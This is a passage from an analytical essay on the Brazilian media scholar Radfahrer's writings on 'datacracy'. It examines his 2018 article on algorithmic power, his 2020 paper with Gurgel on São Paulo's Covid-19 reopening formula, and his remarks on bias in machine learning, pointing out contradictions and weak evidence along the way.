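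Later that month, in his column on Postman, Radfahrer provided the best objection to his own proposal. He wrote that technical experts ignore areas where efficiency is irrelevant, such as citizenship and education, and that the results are usually disastrous when a situation calls for flexible rules. About two weeks earlier, he had included education among the services he wanted to make self-regulating.

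### The thesis

The thesis covered social networks and smart cities, which run their equipment and services through networked devices and automation. The FAPESP profile does not describe the method or conclusion, and the thesis does not seem to be online.

The April column is probably one of those in which Radfahrer tried out the thesis's ideas. If so, the thesis probably had a hopeful side. His two later papers on datacracy are theoretical, with no fieldwork, so the thesis may have been the same, but this is a guess. He doesn't cite the thesis in either paper, so readers can't tell which of the arguments an examining board had already accepted.

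### From promise to threat

Radfahrer (2018) returned to the subject in *O meio é a mediação* ("The medium is the mediation"). By then he was leading a research group called Datacracia and had become much more pessimistic. The article applies the theory of Jesús Martín-Barbero, a communication scholar based in Colombia, who argued that audiences interpret the media through their own culture instead of passively absorbing them. Radfahrer thinks this is still true, but that social networks now do much of the interpreting. A social network chooses different material for each user and records the response, whereas a newspaper sends everyone the same pages and a telephone line only carries a message.

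In his English abstract, Radfahrer defines datacracies as "regimes in which databases and algorithms have great influence on decision making". This definition is broad enough to cover almost any modern state, since governments have long based decisions on censuses and tax records. In the article, he writes that whoever controls the data has the real power, and compares the owners of the "digital empires" to European missionaries who dazzled indigenous people.

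According to Radfahrer, this power comes from combining what people say online with what they do, including their purchases, movements and contacts. This makes it easy to work out how each person thinks, and then to persuade them of anything. Whoever runs the system could change how part of the population behaves by selecting its information, restricting its contacts or using force. They could also find pockets of opposition and eliminate them before they became a real threat.

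He reuses some of the 2015 column to reach the opposite conclusion. Both texts say that advertisers and big "information merchants" already use these methods. In 2015 he gave this as a reason for the public to share in the benefits, but in 2018 he treats it as a sign that an invasion of privacy that spy agencies would envy has become normal. He also writes that machines making decisions for people are essentially incompatible with human freedom, which seems to rule out the self-regulating city. He doesn't say in the article that he has changed his mind, or why. The same year, he published a conference paper, *The controlled metropolis: why "smart cities" can hardly be creative*.

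The claim about persuasion is too strong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. The chatbots did change opinions, but tailoring their arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point on average, so knowing a lot about someone does not make that person easy to persuade. The experiments tested conversations rather than years of filtered news, so they do not refute his worry about selection. His point about finding and removing opponents is more serious and doesn't depend on persuasion, since a government needs only location and contact data to do this.

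His examples are also weaker than his theory. To show how far datacracy has spread, he mentions the German football club TSG Hoffenheim, whose players trained with sensors in their kit, and the London Underground, which Microsoft said its software was helping to automate. A football club is not a political regime, and in both cases his source is the company selling the technology. The London example does raise the good question of whether a foreign company should be analysing a capital's traffic data.

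Radfahrer contradicts himself about responsibility in the article. Near the beginning, he writes that technologies have intentions, responsibility and moral agency. Later he writes that objects have no intentions and can be causally but not morally responsible. By the end, he again attributes moral agency to them. He takes much of this from postphenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies how technologies shape what people perceive and do. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom he quotes, claims more modestly that people should consider the moral effects of objects when they design and use them, which does not involve blaming a car for an accident.

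### A formula for reopening São Paulo

Two years later, Radfahrer studied a real government decision, São Paulo state's plan for reopening from its Covid-19 quarantine. The state ordered the quarantine on 22 March 2020 and published the plan about two months later. *Plano São Paulo, estratégia para uma datacracia* (Radfahrer and Gurgel, 2020) treats the plan as an algorithm that a government used to make policy. Dani Gurgel was a doctoral student at ECA-USP and a member of Radfahrer's research group.

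The plan gave each region of the state two kinds of score. The first measured hospital capacity, as a weighted average of the share of intensive-care beds in use and the number of these beds per 100,000 people. The second measured the spread of the disease, by comparing new cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the last seven days with those of the previous seven. The scores put the region in one of four phases, from red (maximum alert) through orange and yellow to green (partial opening). Each phase had fixed rules for each kind of business. Beauty salons, for example, had to stay closed in red and orange, but could open with reduced hours at 40% of capacity in yellow and 60% in green.

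Radfahrer and Gurgel see a political advantage in this for the state government, which did not have to defend each reopening separately because the decisions seemed to come from the data. The people who wrote the formula had actually made them in advance. This is the best observation in Radfahrer's writing on datacracy, and it applies to far more than the pandemic.

It also undermines the paper's own definition of a datacracy as a form of government whose power to decide comes from data that algorithms and large computer systems collect and manage, rather than from the people, a ruling group or the rich. In São Paulo the power came from the state government, which issued the formula by decree and could rewrite it. The plan didn't involve Big Data either, since anyone with the hospital figures and a calculator could have worked out the phase. The paper anticipates this objection by saying,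 correctly, that an algorithm doesn't have to be software, but its definition of datacracy requires large and highly dynamic computer systems. The plan is a better example of technocracy, or rule by experts, which the paper describes as datacracy's predecessor.

The changes to the formula show how little the data determined the government's decisions. At first, a region could enter the green phase only if fewer than 60% of its intensive-care beds were occupied. After two months the government raised the limit to 75%, saying that hospitals were resuming planned operations. In October it extended the calculation period to 28 days. On 30 November, the day after the municipal elections, it went back to seven days and returned the state capital from green to yellow. A 28-day average responds more slowly to a rise in cases, so the timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove a motive and the authors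 don't allege one.

They write that the criteria had changed six times by January 2021, but two of the six decrees they cite are the original quarantine order and the one that created the plan, which leaves four changes. That is still a lot for a formula meant to let businesses plan ahead.

The paper is clearer about blame than the 2018 article. Radfahrer and Gurgel write that any will in an algorithm belongs to the people who made it, knowingly or not. Treating the algorithm as an independent agent excuses those people, much as a soldier might excuse himself by claiming he only followed orders. They consider computers useful in public administration for purely technical tasks such as planning delivery routes, but think that in medicine, justice and welfare a program may lack the data or the experience to judge what is right.

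Their own example of a bridge shows why that line is hard to draw. A driver, a motorcyclist, a child and an old person with shopping bags would each design it differently, so even engineering involves choosing whose needs count. Planning delivery routes involves the same choice, because the routes determine whose street gets the lorries.

Their remedies are the most practical Radfahrer has proposed. They argue that governments should open their algorithms to the public and let people change the inputs, at least in a simulation as simple as possible. People should question every variable and its weight, and ask what the system counts as success. The São Paulo plan supports the case for openness, since the authors could see the limit move from 60% to 75% because the state had published the criteria. With a public simulator, residents could also have checked which regions would have stayed closed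 under the old limit.

One of their conditions, that a system cannot weigh cost savings against a reduction in deaths, is less convincing. Any rule for reopening shops during an epidemic weighs people's incomes against the risk of infection, even if the formula doesn't state how. It would be more consistent with their argument to demand that governments publish and defend this trade-off.

### Artificial intelligence and the radio column

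In these papers Radfahrer does not repeat his 2014 warning about a superintelligent machine with its own aims. The 2018 article describes the Singularity as a form of mysticism, as he had done in *Deus ex-machina*. He writes that companies sell artificial intelligence as rational and wise, but deliver many people's doubts, prejudices and bad habits, combined and magnified by systems that cannot understand them. He also points to the engineers and warehouse workers behind the apparent magic, and argues that companies would not employ so many if machines could do everything. This was a fair description of 2018, but it does not show how many people the companies will need later.

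This time he gives evidence for the prejudice, which he seldom did in Folha. He cites research by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues on sexist distortions in machine learning, and an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into software that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. It found the software biased against black defendants. Other researchers disputed ProPublica's measure of fairness because a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for black and white defendants. The dispute strengthens his case for examining what a system counts as success, since someone has to choose between the measures.

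According to his FAPESP profile, he also has a weekly column on the subject, "Datacracia", on Rádio USP, the university's radio station. The profile gives no start date, and its text is too old to confirm that the column was still running in 2025. He probably began it after giving up his weekly Folha column to make time for research, because he set out his plans in his farewell and did not mention radio.
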